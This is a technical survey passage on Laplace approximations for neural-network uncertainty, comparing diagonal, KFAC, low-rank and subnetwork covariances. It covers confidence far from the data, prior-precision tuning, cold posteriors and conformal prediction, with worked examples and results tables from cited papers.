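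Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a Gaussian over the weights of a two-class network keeps the confidence below a limit smaller than 100 per cent. In the outermost region the Jacobian also grows in proportion to $t$, so the standard deviation of the linearised logit does too. If the logit has mean $at$ and standard deviation $bt$, the probit formula gives a confidence of

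$$s\!\left(\frac{at}{\sqrt{1+\pi b^2t^2/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; s\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;\frac{a}{b}\right) \approx s\!\left(1.6\,\frac{a}{b}\right).$$

A logit of $10t$ with standard deviation $4t$ therefore levels off at a confidence of about 98 per cent. If the variance is 50 times too small, as the diagonal's was along the open direction of the two-weight example, the standard deviation is only $0.57t$ and the confidence levels off within a trillionth of 100 per cent. The theorem holds in both cases. Levelling off at 75 per cent would require a standard deviation of about $14.5t$, which is larger than the logit.

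The proof requires only that the Gaussian has some variance in every direction. It covers a full covariance, a diagonal one and even a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, over the whole network or the last layer alone. For the last layer, the bound on the confidence is

$$s\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ holds the trained weights of that layer and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction. Judged by this bound, a diagonal posterior looks at least as good as the full one it came from, because its smallest variance is never lower. The bound is a worst case over all directions, so it can't reveal that the diagonal has far too little variance in the directions that matter for a particular input.

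The theorem covers two classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues ran experiments on networks with more classes. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by 2,000 and compared the results with those on ordinary test images. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training data and measure | MAP | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal, all layers | KFAC, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: confidence on test digits | 99.2 | 98.4 | 84.5 | 92.9 |
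| MNIST: confidence on scaled noise | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| MNIST: AUROC for scaled noise | 0.1 | 9.6 | 53.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10: confidence on test images | 97.1 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10: confidence on scaled noise | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-10: AUROC for scaled noise | 10.9 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 87.6 |

The MAP networks were more confident on noise than on almost any real image, which is why their AUROCs are close to zero. On MNIST, the diagonal posterior was as confident on noise as on digits, so its confidence did not separate the two, while KFAC separated them well. The diagonal posterior's confidence on digits was also much too low, since such networks nearly always classify them correctly. On CIFAR-10, the diagonal posterior did about as well as KFAC, and the last-layer posterior did best.

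The last-layer posterior still gave noise a confidence of 99.9 per cent on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the eigenvalues of its covariance were too small. If so, the theorem's guarantee holds here but has no practical value. The test was also fairly easy, because they chose the prior variance partly to give low confidence on uniform noise, and the test images were the same kind of noise after scaling. The diagonal and KFAC predictions averaged 20 sampled networks, so the theorem, which applies to linearised networks, does not cover them.

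Lowering confidence far from the training data can also lower it substantially near the data. In the two-class version of their experiment, Kristiadi and colleagues trained on the two digits that are hardest to tell apart. Last-layer Laplace lowered average confidence from 100 to 67.5 per cent on noise scaled by 100, but also from 99.9 to 79.4 per cent on real digits.

The logit's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate, so the confidence never falls to an even split between the classes. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add a Gaussian process that behaves like infinitely many extra ReLU units spread over the input space. With suitably centred and scaled inputs, its variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. In the example with logit $10t$ and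 standard deviation $4t$, adding $t^3$ to the variance lowers the confidence to 81 per cent at $t=100$ and 54 per cent at $t=10{,}000$. Far enough out, the cubic term dominates the original covariance, so errors in a diagonal posterior no longer matter there. The method doesn't correct errors closer to the data, and it adds a scale that the user has to choose.

In *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) instead raise the variance on chosen inputs. They add hidden units to a trained network and set their outgoing weights to zero, which leaves every output unchanged. In the last layer, the derivative of the output with respect to one of these zero weights is the new unit's activation, so the weight adds variance wherever the unit is active. They then train the incoming weights to give high uncertainty on a set of outliers and low uncertainty on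 the data. For a diagonal posterior with linearised predictions, they prove that the extra units never lower the output variance. The method can therefore help where the variance is too low but not where it is too high, and it needs example outliers in advance.

Real images can't be 2,000 times brighter than the brightest pixel, but networks can also be overconfident on inputs much closer to the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues started from noise images and adjusted them, within a small range, to maximise the MAP network's confidence. On the resulting images for MNIST, the diagonal posterior had a confidence of 99.6 per cent and KFAC had 91.3 per cent.

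### New hospitals, corrupted images and other realistic shifts

On images from a new source, a classifier's confidence should fall as far as its accuracy does, and its uncertainty should be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Laplace approximations do much better at matching confidence to accuracy than at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. When Daxberger and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a last-layer Laplace posterior lowered the average confidence on unfamiliar images by 20 points but hardly changed the AUROC.

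| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 76.1% | 92.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace, most robust to shift | 55.7% | 92.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8% | 88.7 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 65.4% | 94.0 |

The figures average over house numbers, scene photographs and CIFAR-100 images, and the pattern is the same on each. The robust variant's largest gain in AUROC was half a point, on the scenes, where its confidence fell by 21 points. The ensemble lowered confidence less than the robust Laplace variant but ranked the images better, possibly because the predictions of separately trained networks differ in ways that a Gaussian around one solution doesn't capture.

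The probit formula helps explain why the ranking barely changes. If every input had the same logit variance, the formula would lower every confidence and leave the order unchanged. The ranking can improve only if unfamiliar inputs have more variance than the MAP network's confidence already suggests.

The choice between a diagonal and a KFAC covariance also tends to affect the level of confidence more than the ranking of inputs by confidence. *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig, 2020) compared the two in the last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10. On images of house numbers, the average confidence was 64.3 per cent with the diagonal and 48.4 per cent with KFAC, but the AUROCs were 0.933 and 0.939. On CIFAR-100 images, the diagonal had a slightly higher AUROC, at 0.889 against 0.880.

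In that test the diagonal was also more confident on familiar images, at 94.8 per cent against 85.7. When all weights are treated as uncertain, the diagonal is usually the less confident of the two. One likely reason for the difference is that the last layer has only a few thousand weights for 50,000 training images, so the diagonal's excess variance can't accumulate as it does over millions of weights. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the two covariances gave almost the same confidence on every test set.

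Kristiadi and colleagues found that, when the weights in all layers were treated as uncertain, the diagonal and KFAC approximations both lowered a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on images of house numbers from 62.5 to about 43 per cent. The AUROC fell slightly, from 95.8 to 95.5 with the diagonal and 94.8 with KFAC.

A full covariance over all weights can improve the ranking further. Daxberger and colleagues trained a small FashionMNIST network with each covariance structure in turn. On handwritten characters, its AUROC was 0.832 with the diagonal, 0.836 with KFAC and 0.876 with the full GGN. This is limited evidence, from only three runs of one small network, but it suggests that correlations that both the diagonal and KFAC discard, such as those between layers, contribute to the ranking.

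Lower confidence can improve calibration under shift even if the posterior doesn't detect the shift. Suppose a classifier has 95 per cent accuracy and 97 per cent average confidence on ordinary images, and 75 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent average confidence on blurred ones. Lowering every confidence by 15 points makes average confidence equal accuracy on the blurred images, but leaves the classifier 13 points underconfident on the ordinary ones.

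This may explain some of the good results for Laplace approximations on corrupted data. Daxberger and colleagues found that every Bayesian method they tried was better calibrated than the MAP network on rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and that the most robust Laplace variant did best. Kristiadi and colleagues tested digits rotated by increasing angles using the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. All their Laplace variants scored better than the MAP network, including the all-layer diagonal, which gave such low confidence on upright digits.

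Daxberger and colleagues also tested last-layer Laplace on five data sets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts arise naturally: tissue slides from new hospitals, satellite images from new regions and years, online comments about different demographic groups, product reviews by new reviewers, and satellite estimates of wealth in new countries. They tuned the prior precision on validation data from the original sources only. Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP network, especially on the shifted data, and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling. Because temperature scaling assigns no uncertainty to the weights, these tests give little evidence that the posterior itself caused the improvement. All five posteriors used KFAC or a full covariance, so the tests provide no support for a diagonal one.

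Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, ran a larger comparison on WILDS that included last-layer Laplace with both diagonal and KFAC covariances. They added a signed calibration error, which averages accuracy minus confidence over the bins without taking absolute values, so a positive score means underconfidence and a negative one overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions could cancel, but the signed score was usually very close in size to the ordinary one, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions. A signed score would have shown the direction of the error in many of the cases where the ECE alone leaves it unclear.

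Seligmann and colleagues found that combining several posteriors, each around a separately trained network, generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin, except when fine-tuning large language transformers. In that setting, a variational posterior with independent weights in the last layer was among the methods that were much more accurate than the rest. This is further evidence that assuming independent weights doesn't by itself make a posterior useless.

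Much of the drop in performance on slides from new hospitals came from batch normalisation rather than from the unfamiliar slides themselves. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights can't represent this error, because batch normalisation's stored averages distort the features before they reach that layer. Good calibration on the hospital data may therefore come more from lower confidence overall than from an ability to identify unfamiliar slides.

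Self-driving cars are another setting where shifts are hard to avoid. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a linearised KFAC posterior to a network that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects in driving scenes. Each box has nine outputs, so computing the Jacobian for a scene with 100 boxes would take 900 backward passes. The method instead perturbs the weights slightly in a fixed number of random directions drawn from the posterior and measures how much the boxes move, which takes one forward pass per direction.

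Their printed formula for the covariance inverts an average over training examples and adds no prior. Code that followed it literally would repeat the error of averaging instead of summing, making the intervals around the boxes far too wide.

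## Can tuning the scale repair the estimates?

Tuning can correct a covariance that is wrong by a constant factor, for example because code averaged the curvature instead of summing it, but it can't correct a diagonal covariance that is too wide in some directions and too narrow in others. Most published Laplace results rely on a tuned prior precision, so the remaining error depends heavily on the tuning data.

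### Three ways to choose the prior precision

A common way is to keep the trained weights fixed and choose the $\delta$ that gives held-out data the highest likelihood:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_\delta \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{validation}} \log p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}, \delta), \qquad \Sigma(\delta) = (G+\delta I)^{-1}.$$

A grid search takes little computation, because $G$ stays the same for every $\delta$. The best $\delta$ usually differs from the weight decay used in training, so the Gaussian no longer approximates the posterior that training was meant to maximize. Kristiadi and colleagues accept this and describe the step as tuning the uncertainty separately from the predictions.

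Maximising the evidence needs no validation data. Once the prior's own normalising constant is included, the Laplace estimate of the log evidence is

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\delta) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta^*) - \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 - \frac12\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{G}{\delta}\Big).$$

The middle term falls when the prior is too narrow for the trained weights. The last term falls when the prior is much wider than the posterior. Setting the derivative to zero gives

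$$\delta\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 = \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$. The sum $\gamma$ roughly counts the directions that the data constrain. It is also the total output variance on the training set, in units of the noise variance, which a diagonal approximation overstates.

Immer and colleagues instead adjust the prior precision during training. Every few epochs they compute the curvature at the current weights, take up to 100 gradient steps on the log evidence, and resume training with the new weight decay. Each layer has its own prior precision, and the same steps can adjust the noise variance. They optimised around 400 of these hyperparameters for one residual network, far too many for a grid search. With KFAC curvature computed every ten epochs, training took about twice as long as usual.

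This method also changes the trained network. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the test NLL was 0.680 with cross-validated weight decay, 0.644 with KFAC evidence and 0.600 with diagonal empirical Fisher evidence. For a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, the diagonal version lowered accuracy from 88.1 to 85.7 per cent, while KFAC raised it to 89.8. Across 30 residual networks on CIFAR-100, the diagonal evidence had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with test accuracy.

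A diagonal approximation can therefore help to choose regularisation and architecture, although Immer and colleagues note that it often predicts worse than denser approximations. The results give little information about its error bars. On the regression data sets, the MAP network with tuned hyperparameters predicted as well as the posterior average.

### One multiplier for two errors

In the regression with two correlated weights, the exact variance was 0.005 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), and the diagonal approximation gave 0.0099 in both directions. Multiplying the approximate variance by 0.505 corrects it along (1, 1), but correcting it along (1, −1) takes a multiplier of 50.5. Any multiplier in between overestimates the variance along (1, 1) and underestimates it along (1, −1), by factors whose product is 100.

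Changing the prior precision is even less flexible. The diagonal variance is $1/(100+\delta)$, which stays below 0.01 for any positive $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 100$ removes the excess variance along (1, 1), but no positive $\delta$ brings the variance along (1, −1) close to 0.5.

Suppose the validation inputs have the same proportions as the training inputs, with 99 copies of (1, 1) for every two odd ones. The expected validation likelihood is highest at a variance of 0.0063, or a $\delta$ of about 60. The variance is then 25 per cent too large along (1, 1) and 80 times too small along (1, −1), where it was 50 times too small before tuning. The gain in log-likelihood is only about 0.00001 nats per example, because the change in variance is small compared with the noise variance of 1. A real validation set would give almost no information about which value is better.

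Tuning matters more when there are many weights. In the example with 1,024 weights and data along a single direction, the exact variance is 0.005 along the data and 1 in every other direction. If the trained weights have a squared length of 1, the exact evidence is highest at a $\delta$ very close to 1. The diagonal evidence, which replaces the eigenvalues in $\gamma$ with the diagonal entries of $G$, is highest at a $\delta$ of 14.

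| How $\delta$ is chosen for the diagonal | $\delta$ | Variance along the data | Variance in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at its true value | 1 | 167 times too large | 1.2 times too small |
| Diagonal evidence | 14 | 14 times too large | 14 times too small |
| Validation likelihood on familiar data | 200 | Correct | 200 times too small |

Anyone who checked the last posterior only on familiar data would conclude that tuning had repaired it.

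### Cold posteriors and weighted likelihoods

Instead of changing the prior, one can raise the whole posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the covariance by $T$ without moving the centre. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that temperatures below 1 often improve the predictions of Bayesian neural networks, which they called the cold posterior effect. Other researchers have attributed it to data augmentation, a wrong likelihood or a poor prior. Odgers and colleagues show that a diagonal approximation alone can cause it, even if the likelihood and prior are correct.

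They tested this on real regression data sets with a model whose exact posterior they could compute, a weighted sum of 500 fixed bump-shaped functions. For each of 15 splits, they found the temperature at which the diagonal posterior's predictions came closest to the exact ones, under several measures of distance. This temperature was below 1 on the training data and on familiar test data. On unfamiliar test data it was always higher, and often above 1. In their one-direction example, a temperature that is too low does much less harm on familiar data than one that is too high. Tuning the temperature on familiar data therefore does little to prevent a posterior that is too narrow.

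A related method gives the likelihood a weight $\kappa$ and leaves the prior alone. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Inconsistency in Bayesian Deep Learning via Generalized Laplace Approximation*, apply this to the Laplace covariance:

$$\Sigma_\kappa = (\kappa G+\delta I)^{-1} = \frac1\kappa\Big(G+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Weighting the likelihood is thus the same as dividing the prior precision by $\kappa$ and then dividing the resulting covariance by $\kappa$. It would also move the posterior's peak, but Chen and colleagues keep the approximation centred on the trained weights.

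They averaged 50 sampled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with $\kappa$ and levelled off above $\kappa = 1$ for the diagonal. For KFAC on MNIST, it levelled off below 1. They attribute the difference to the size of the KFAC curvature, since the last layer's curvature matrix had a norm of about 10⁹. A norm that large could also come from summing both Kronecker factors over the data when one should be averaged.

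On unfamiliar images they preferred a small $\kappa$ because its predictions had higher entropy (they were more evenly spread over the classes). This is weak evidence about the best value. A smaller $\kappa$ widens the posterior and tends to raise the entropy on every input, and entropy alone doesn't measure calibration or how well the scores separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### Why the evidence can choose the wrong noise level

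A diagonal covariance also distorts the noise level and signal strength that come from maximising the evidence. Harvey and colleagues study linear regression with a signal amplitude $\sigma_f$, a noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a fixed prior on the weights. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sigma_f^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Phi^\top\Phi)}{N\sigma^2},$$

where $\Phi$ holds the input features, one row per example. They learn both hyperparameters by maximising the evidence lower bound, the objective of variational inference. In linear regression, the highest value of this bound over diagonal covariances equals the diagonal Laplace evidence, so the bias affects both methods. In the two-weight example, it is 1.6 nats below the true log evidence.

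The update for the noise variance shows where the bias comes from:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac1N\Big(\text{squared residuals} + \text{total output variance on the training set}\Big).$$

A diagonal covariance overstates the second term, so the estimated noise is too high. The update for $\sigma_f$ has the same variance in its denominator, so the estimated signal is too low. The total variance is $\sigma^2\gamma$, so the update settles where $\sigma^2$ equals the sum of the squared residuals divided by $N-\gamma$. For 100 examples whose squared residuals sum to 90, an exact $\gamma$ of 10 gives a noise variance of 1.0, and a diagonal $\gamma$ of 40 gives 1.5.

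The lower signal-to-noise ratio also worsens the predictions. Harvey and colleagues prove that it raises the training mean squared error, because the fitted weights shrink towards zero. A diagonal covariance with learned hyperparameters can therefore make even the average prediction underfit.

They confirmed the bias on synthetic data with 20 examples and 1,024 features, where the diagonal posterior had high uncertainty even near the training points. Learning the prior variance as well made the bias worse, because the update for the prior variance includes the total variance of the weights, which a diagonal posterior understates. The bias should fade as the data set grows. A well-chosen temperature can also remove it. They showed this with a low-rank plus diagonal covariance, but the best temperature depended on the rank. Their theorems do not cover neural networks.

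### Unconverged training and normalisation layers

Even with the exact curvature, the evidence can give a poor prior precision for a modern network. The formula $\delta = \gamma/\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ assumes that the trained weights minimise the regularised loss. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, point out that practitioners almost never train to convergence. The norm of the weights then depends partly on the optimiser and on when training stopped. If the norm is ten times too large, the formula gives a prior precision roughly a hundred times too small. In a toy regression, too small a prior precision made the error bars wider than the spread of the targets.

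Their remedy keeps the network's predictions, Jacobian and curvature, but replaces the trained weights in the evidence formula. They find the weights $\theta_\star$ that minimise the regularised loss of the linearised network, which is a convex problem, and put $\lVert\theta_\star\rVert^2$ in the formula. They then alternate between updating $\theta_\star$ and $\delta$. Training the original network for longer didn't help; the predictions based on the two sets of weights moved further apart.

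Normalisation layers add another problem. The weights before them have an arbitrary scale, and the curvature of the loss with respect to them changes with that scale. If the prior precision for those weights changes by the same factor as the curvature, the output variance stays the same. A prior precision shared with other layers can't adjust in this way, so the output variance depends on the scale. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate prior precision for each normalised group of weights, which in practice usually means one per layer.

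The comparison of evidence formulas used networks with at most 46,000 weights, small enough to compute the full curvature. All versions had the same mean predictions, so differences in NLL came only from the variance. For a residual network on MNIST, the NLL was 0.252 with the trained weights in the formula and 0.017 with $\theta_\star$. Separate prior precisions helped only slightly on most classifiers but much more on an image-reconstruction network, where they lowered the NLL from −1.79 to −2.24.

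The correction also lowered the NLL of ResNet-50, a network with 23 million weights, from 0.567 to 0.194 on CIFAR-10, using KFAC, batch normalisation and a prior precision for each layer. A simplified formula that drops the constant term of the linearised network lowered it further, to 0.109. The simplified formula also did best on a version of the network without normalisation, where its derivation doesn't hold. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a better overall scale rather than from a more accurate estimate of the evidence.

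### The baseline is one number

Any tuned Laplace approximation for a classifier should beat temperature scaling, which tunes only a single number $T$ that divides the logits. This $T$ is different from the temperature of a cold posterior. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class the network predicts, and it needs no Jacobian or curvature.

If the logit variance were the same for every input, the probit formula would amount to temperature scaling, with a variance of 7.6 corresponding to $T=2$. A Laplace posterior can therefore improve on temperature scaling only if its variance differs usefully between inputs. With a diagonal covariance, the variance can fail to do so even when its average scale is right.

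Kristiadi and colleagues compared the two methods while testing uncertainty units, their name for extra hidden units that raise the variance on chosen inputs. These units are more flexible than a single prior precision. Training minimises the average entropy on familiar images minus the average entropy on outliers, here small ImageNet photographs. It uses a diagonal Fisher from one mini-batch for speed, but the final posterior uses KFAC over the last layer. Adding 512 units to an image classifier and training them took about 20 seconds.

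The table shows ECE and the share of unfamiliar images that are wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Missed, CIFAR-10 | Missed, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 12.2 | 16.6 | 53.1 | 80.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.5 | 4.1 | 47.0 | 77.1 |
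| Last-layer Laplace | 10.9 | 7.0 | 48.5 | 78.3 |
| Last-layer Laplace with uncertainty units | 7.5 | 5.3 | 39.5 | 71.9 |

Temperature scaling gave the best calibration on both data sets, and the uncertainty units were best at detecting unfamiliar images. The Laplace posterior without the units was not tuned, because its prior precision came directly from the weight decay. On CIFAR-10, tuning the prior precision on outliers cut the share of unfamiliar images missed to 23.7 per cent, a larger reduction than the units achieved alone. Adding the units to the tuned posterior lowered it only to 22.9 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the units helped more, lowering the share from 75.4 to 68.4 per cent. Unlike temperature scaling, both the units and the prior tuning used example outliers.

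The ECE values can't follow the usual definition. The CIFAR-10 network was 95 per cent accurate, so overconfidence could add at most 5 points to its ECE, but the table lists 12.2 for the MAP network. Underconfidence is unlikely to explain the gap, since temperature scaling lowered the network's confidence on unfamiliar images and improved its calibration. The ECE values are probably useful only for ranking the methods.

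### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the assumption that the posterior is right with a check on held-out data. For regression, one can score each of $n$ calibration examples by its absolute error divided by the model's stated standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of outcomes, let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. The interval for a new input is then

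$$f(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x).$$

If the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The interval therefore contains the outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the full proof. It makes no assumptions about $\sigma(x)$, so the guarantee holds even when the Laplace posterior is badly wrong.

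The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that coverage after a single calibration varies around $1-\alpha$ with a variance of $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. For 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points with 100 calibration examples and 0.7 with 1,000.

Han, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Split Localized Conformal Prediction*, emphasise that average coverage is weaker than coverage for each input, and that many methods provide only average coverage. In the two-weight example, after calibration on inputs like the training data, the diagonal posterior's 95 per cent intervals cover about 95 per cent of outcomes at (1, 1), 92 per cent at the rare inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 84 per cent at (1, −1), which never occurs in the calibration set. Like the other ways of tuning, $\hat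 q$ applies the same multiplier to every input.

Curvature can still help make the intervals useful. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) uses Gauss-Newton curvature to estimate how the fit would change with each candidate outcome, so it needs no separate calibration set. The method amounts to a conformal correction of linearised Laplace. Huang (2026) warns in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that conformal prediction tends to give uninformative sets when the underlying model is poor. The coverage guarantee can hold even when intervals are far too wide on easy inputs, as long as enough outcomes fall inside them.

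The guarantee no longer applies when new data come from a different source, because the data are no longer exchangeable. Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the standard method then loses its average coverage. Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction…*, studied five ways of training or approximating a network, including Laplace and mean-field variational inference. They conclude that conformal prediction may improve coverage on unfamiliar data if the model is overconfident on the calibration set, and may reduce it if the model is underconfident.

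A diagonal Laplace posterior is often underconfident on familiar data, so calibrating it there can reduce coverage elsewhere. In the example with 1,024 weights, noise variance 1 and inputs of length 1, the diagonal's 95 per cent intervals cover 99 per cent of outcomes along the data and 94 per cent in the other directions before calibration. Conformal prediction multiplies every interval's width by 0.74, which lowers coverage to exactly 95 per cent along the data and to 84 per cent in the other directions.

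## Which richer approximations correct the error, and at what cost?

Restoring correlations between weights can reduce both the diagonal approximation's excess variance near the data and its shortage of variance elsewhere. Most computationally practical methods restore only some of the correlations, so they also need a rule for how much variance to give the directions they leave out. Giving those directions no variance causes overconfidence, which can be worse than the diagonal's.

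### Two ways to discard a direction

Take a linear regression with three weights, noise variance 1 and prior precision 1. Thirty-three training examples have the inputs (1, 1, 1) and two have the inputs (1, −1, 0), so

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 35 & 31 & 33 \\ 31 & 35 & 33 \\ 33 & 33 & 33 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = G + I.$$

The data constrain the direction (1, 1, 1) strongly, with a curvature of 99, and (1, −1, 0) weakly, with a curvature of 4. They do not constrain (1, 1, −2). These three directions are the eigenvectors of $P$, with precisions of 100, 5 and 1.

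Suppose there is room to store only the steepest direction. A *low-rank covariance* lets the weights vary along that direction and nowhere else. A *low-rank precision* keeps the curvature of that direction and adds the prior in every direction. If the columns of $V$ are the stored eigenvectors and $\lambda_i$ their curvatures, the two covariances are

$$\Sigma_{\text{cov}} = V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda_i+\delta}\Big)V^\top, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{prec}} = \Sigma_{\text{cov}} + \frac{1}{\delta}\big(I - VV^\top\big).$$

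Both need the same storage. They differ only in the extra term, which is the prior variance in every discarded direction.

| Posterior | Variance along (1, 1, 1) | Along (1, −1, 0) | Along (1, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 0.010 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Diagonal | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Low-rank covariance | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-rank precision plus prior | 0.010 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both low-rank versions remove the diagonal's excess variance along (1, 1, 1). But the low-rank covariance loses 1.20 of the total variance of 1.21, because it keeps only the steepest directions, where the posterior is narrowest. Away from the data it is even more overconfident than the diagonal. The low-rank precision gives the right variance in the open direction and a variance five times too large in the weakly constrained one.

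For a fixed curvature and prior precision, the low-rank covariance gives a lower bound on the linearised variance of a prediction, and the low-rank precision gives an upper bound.

### Which step loses the most accuracy?

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much error each step from the Hessian down to KFAC adds. They studied influence functions, which estimate how removing a training example and retraining would change a prediction. The estimate multiplies two gradients by the inverse Hessian, which a Laplace approximation uses as its covariance.

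They trained small tanh networks on 1,797 images of digits. To score an approximate inverse, they multiplied training gradients by it and then by the true Hessian, and measured how far the result was from the original gradients. The table shows each step's percentage of the total error for a network of depth 8 and width 16.

| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
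| Hessian to GGN | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| GGN to separate layer blocks | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| Layer blocks to KFAC with corrected eigenvalues | 29.6 | 26.8 | 50.7 |
| Corrected eigenvalues to plain KFAC | 60.2 | 58.1 | 41.0 |

Writing each layer's block as a Kronecker product causes most of the error. Plain KFAC gets both the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues of the block wrong, and the eigenvalues are usually the larger problem.

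A small matrix error can still make influence scores much worse at ranking. Hong and colleagues also retrained networks on random halves of the data, about 5,000 times per setting, to check how well the scores ranked the actual changes. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the interactions between layers caused only 8 per cent of the matrix error but 47 per cent of the loss in ranking quality.

These experiments measure influence functions, not predictive uncertainty, and include no diagonal approximation. Hong and colleagues also ignored every direction with curvature below 0.0001. In a Laplace posterior, those directions keep roughly the prior variance, so the results are weak evidence about uncertainty away from the data.

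### Correcting KFAC's eigenvalues and diagonal

Lee, Humt and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Model Uncertainty of Neural Networks in Sparse Information Form*, build a posterior that corrects KFAC's eigenvalues. "Information form" means describing a Gaussian by its precision instead of its covariance. They use the eigenvectors $U_A$ and $U_B$ of the KFAC factors $A$ and $B$ to define a rotation $U = U_A \otimes U_B$ of the layer's weights. They then rotate each gradient, square its entries and sum the squares to get the new eigenvalues. This is the diagonal Fisher in rotated coordinates, which are usually much closer to the true eigenvectors than the original weight coordinates are. In the earlier example with one weight and two training examples, KFAC gave a curvature of 0.50 instead of 0.18. The corrected eigenvalue is 0.18 because it sums the squared gradients directly.

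The rotation is still approximate, so the diagonal entries come out wrong when one converts back to the original weights. Backpropagation gives the correct entries, and Lee and colleagues add a diagonal matrix $D$ that makes up the difference:

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx U \Lambda\, U^\top + D .$$

They prove that the total squared error of this matrix is never larger than KFAC's, with or without corrected eigenvalues. But the guarantee applies to the precision, and a small error in the precision can cause a large error in the covariance. In the three-weight example, adding 1 to the precision along (1, 1, 1) changes the variance in that direction from 0.0100 to 0.0099, while adding 1 along the open direction halves the variance there.

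To save memory, Lee and colleagues then keep only the largest eigenvalues and recompute $D$ so that the diagonal stays exact. With one exact eigenvector in the three-weight example, $D$ has entries 2, 2 and 0. Adding the prior gives variances of 0.0099, 0.33 and 0.60 along the three directions. The excess variance near the data is gone, and the variance in the open direction is 1.7 times too small, compared with 35 times for the plain diagonal.

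Sampling from this posterior requires inverting an $L \times L$ matrix, where $L$ is the number of eigenvalues the method keeps. With $L = 1{,}000$, that takes about 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹⁸ to invert the full matrix for a layer of a million weights. Because the eigenvectors are approximate, some entries of $D$ can be negative. The sampler divides by the square roots of these entries, so the prior precision has to be large enough to make them all positive. The method also treats layers as independent, so it can't recover the cross-layer interactions that mattered in the influence experiments.

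### Varying only some weights or directions

In the three-weight example, the third weight has the largest true variance, 0.67, and the other two have 0.27 each. A subnetwork posterior that fixes the second weight and keeps a full covariance over the other two gives variances of 0.0099, 0.13 and 0.38 along the three directions. It no longer overestimates the variance in any direction, and its largest underestimate shrinks to a factor of 2.6.

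A diagonal approximation, which is often used to choose weights, would give these three variances of 0.028, 0.028 and 0.029. The third weight would still rank highest, but by only 6 per cent.

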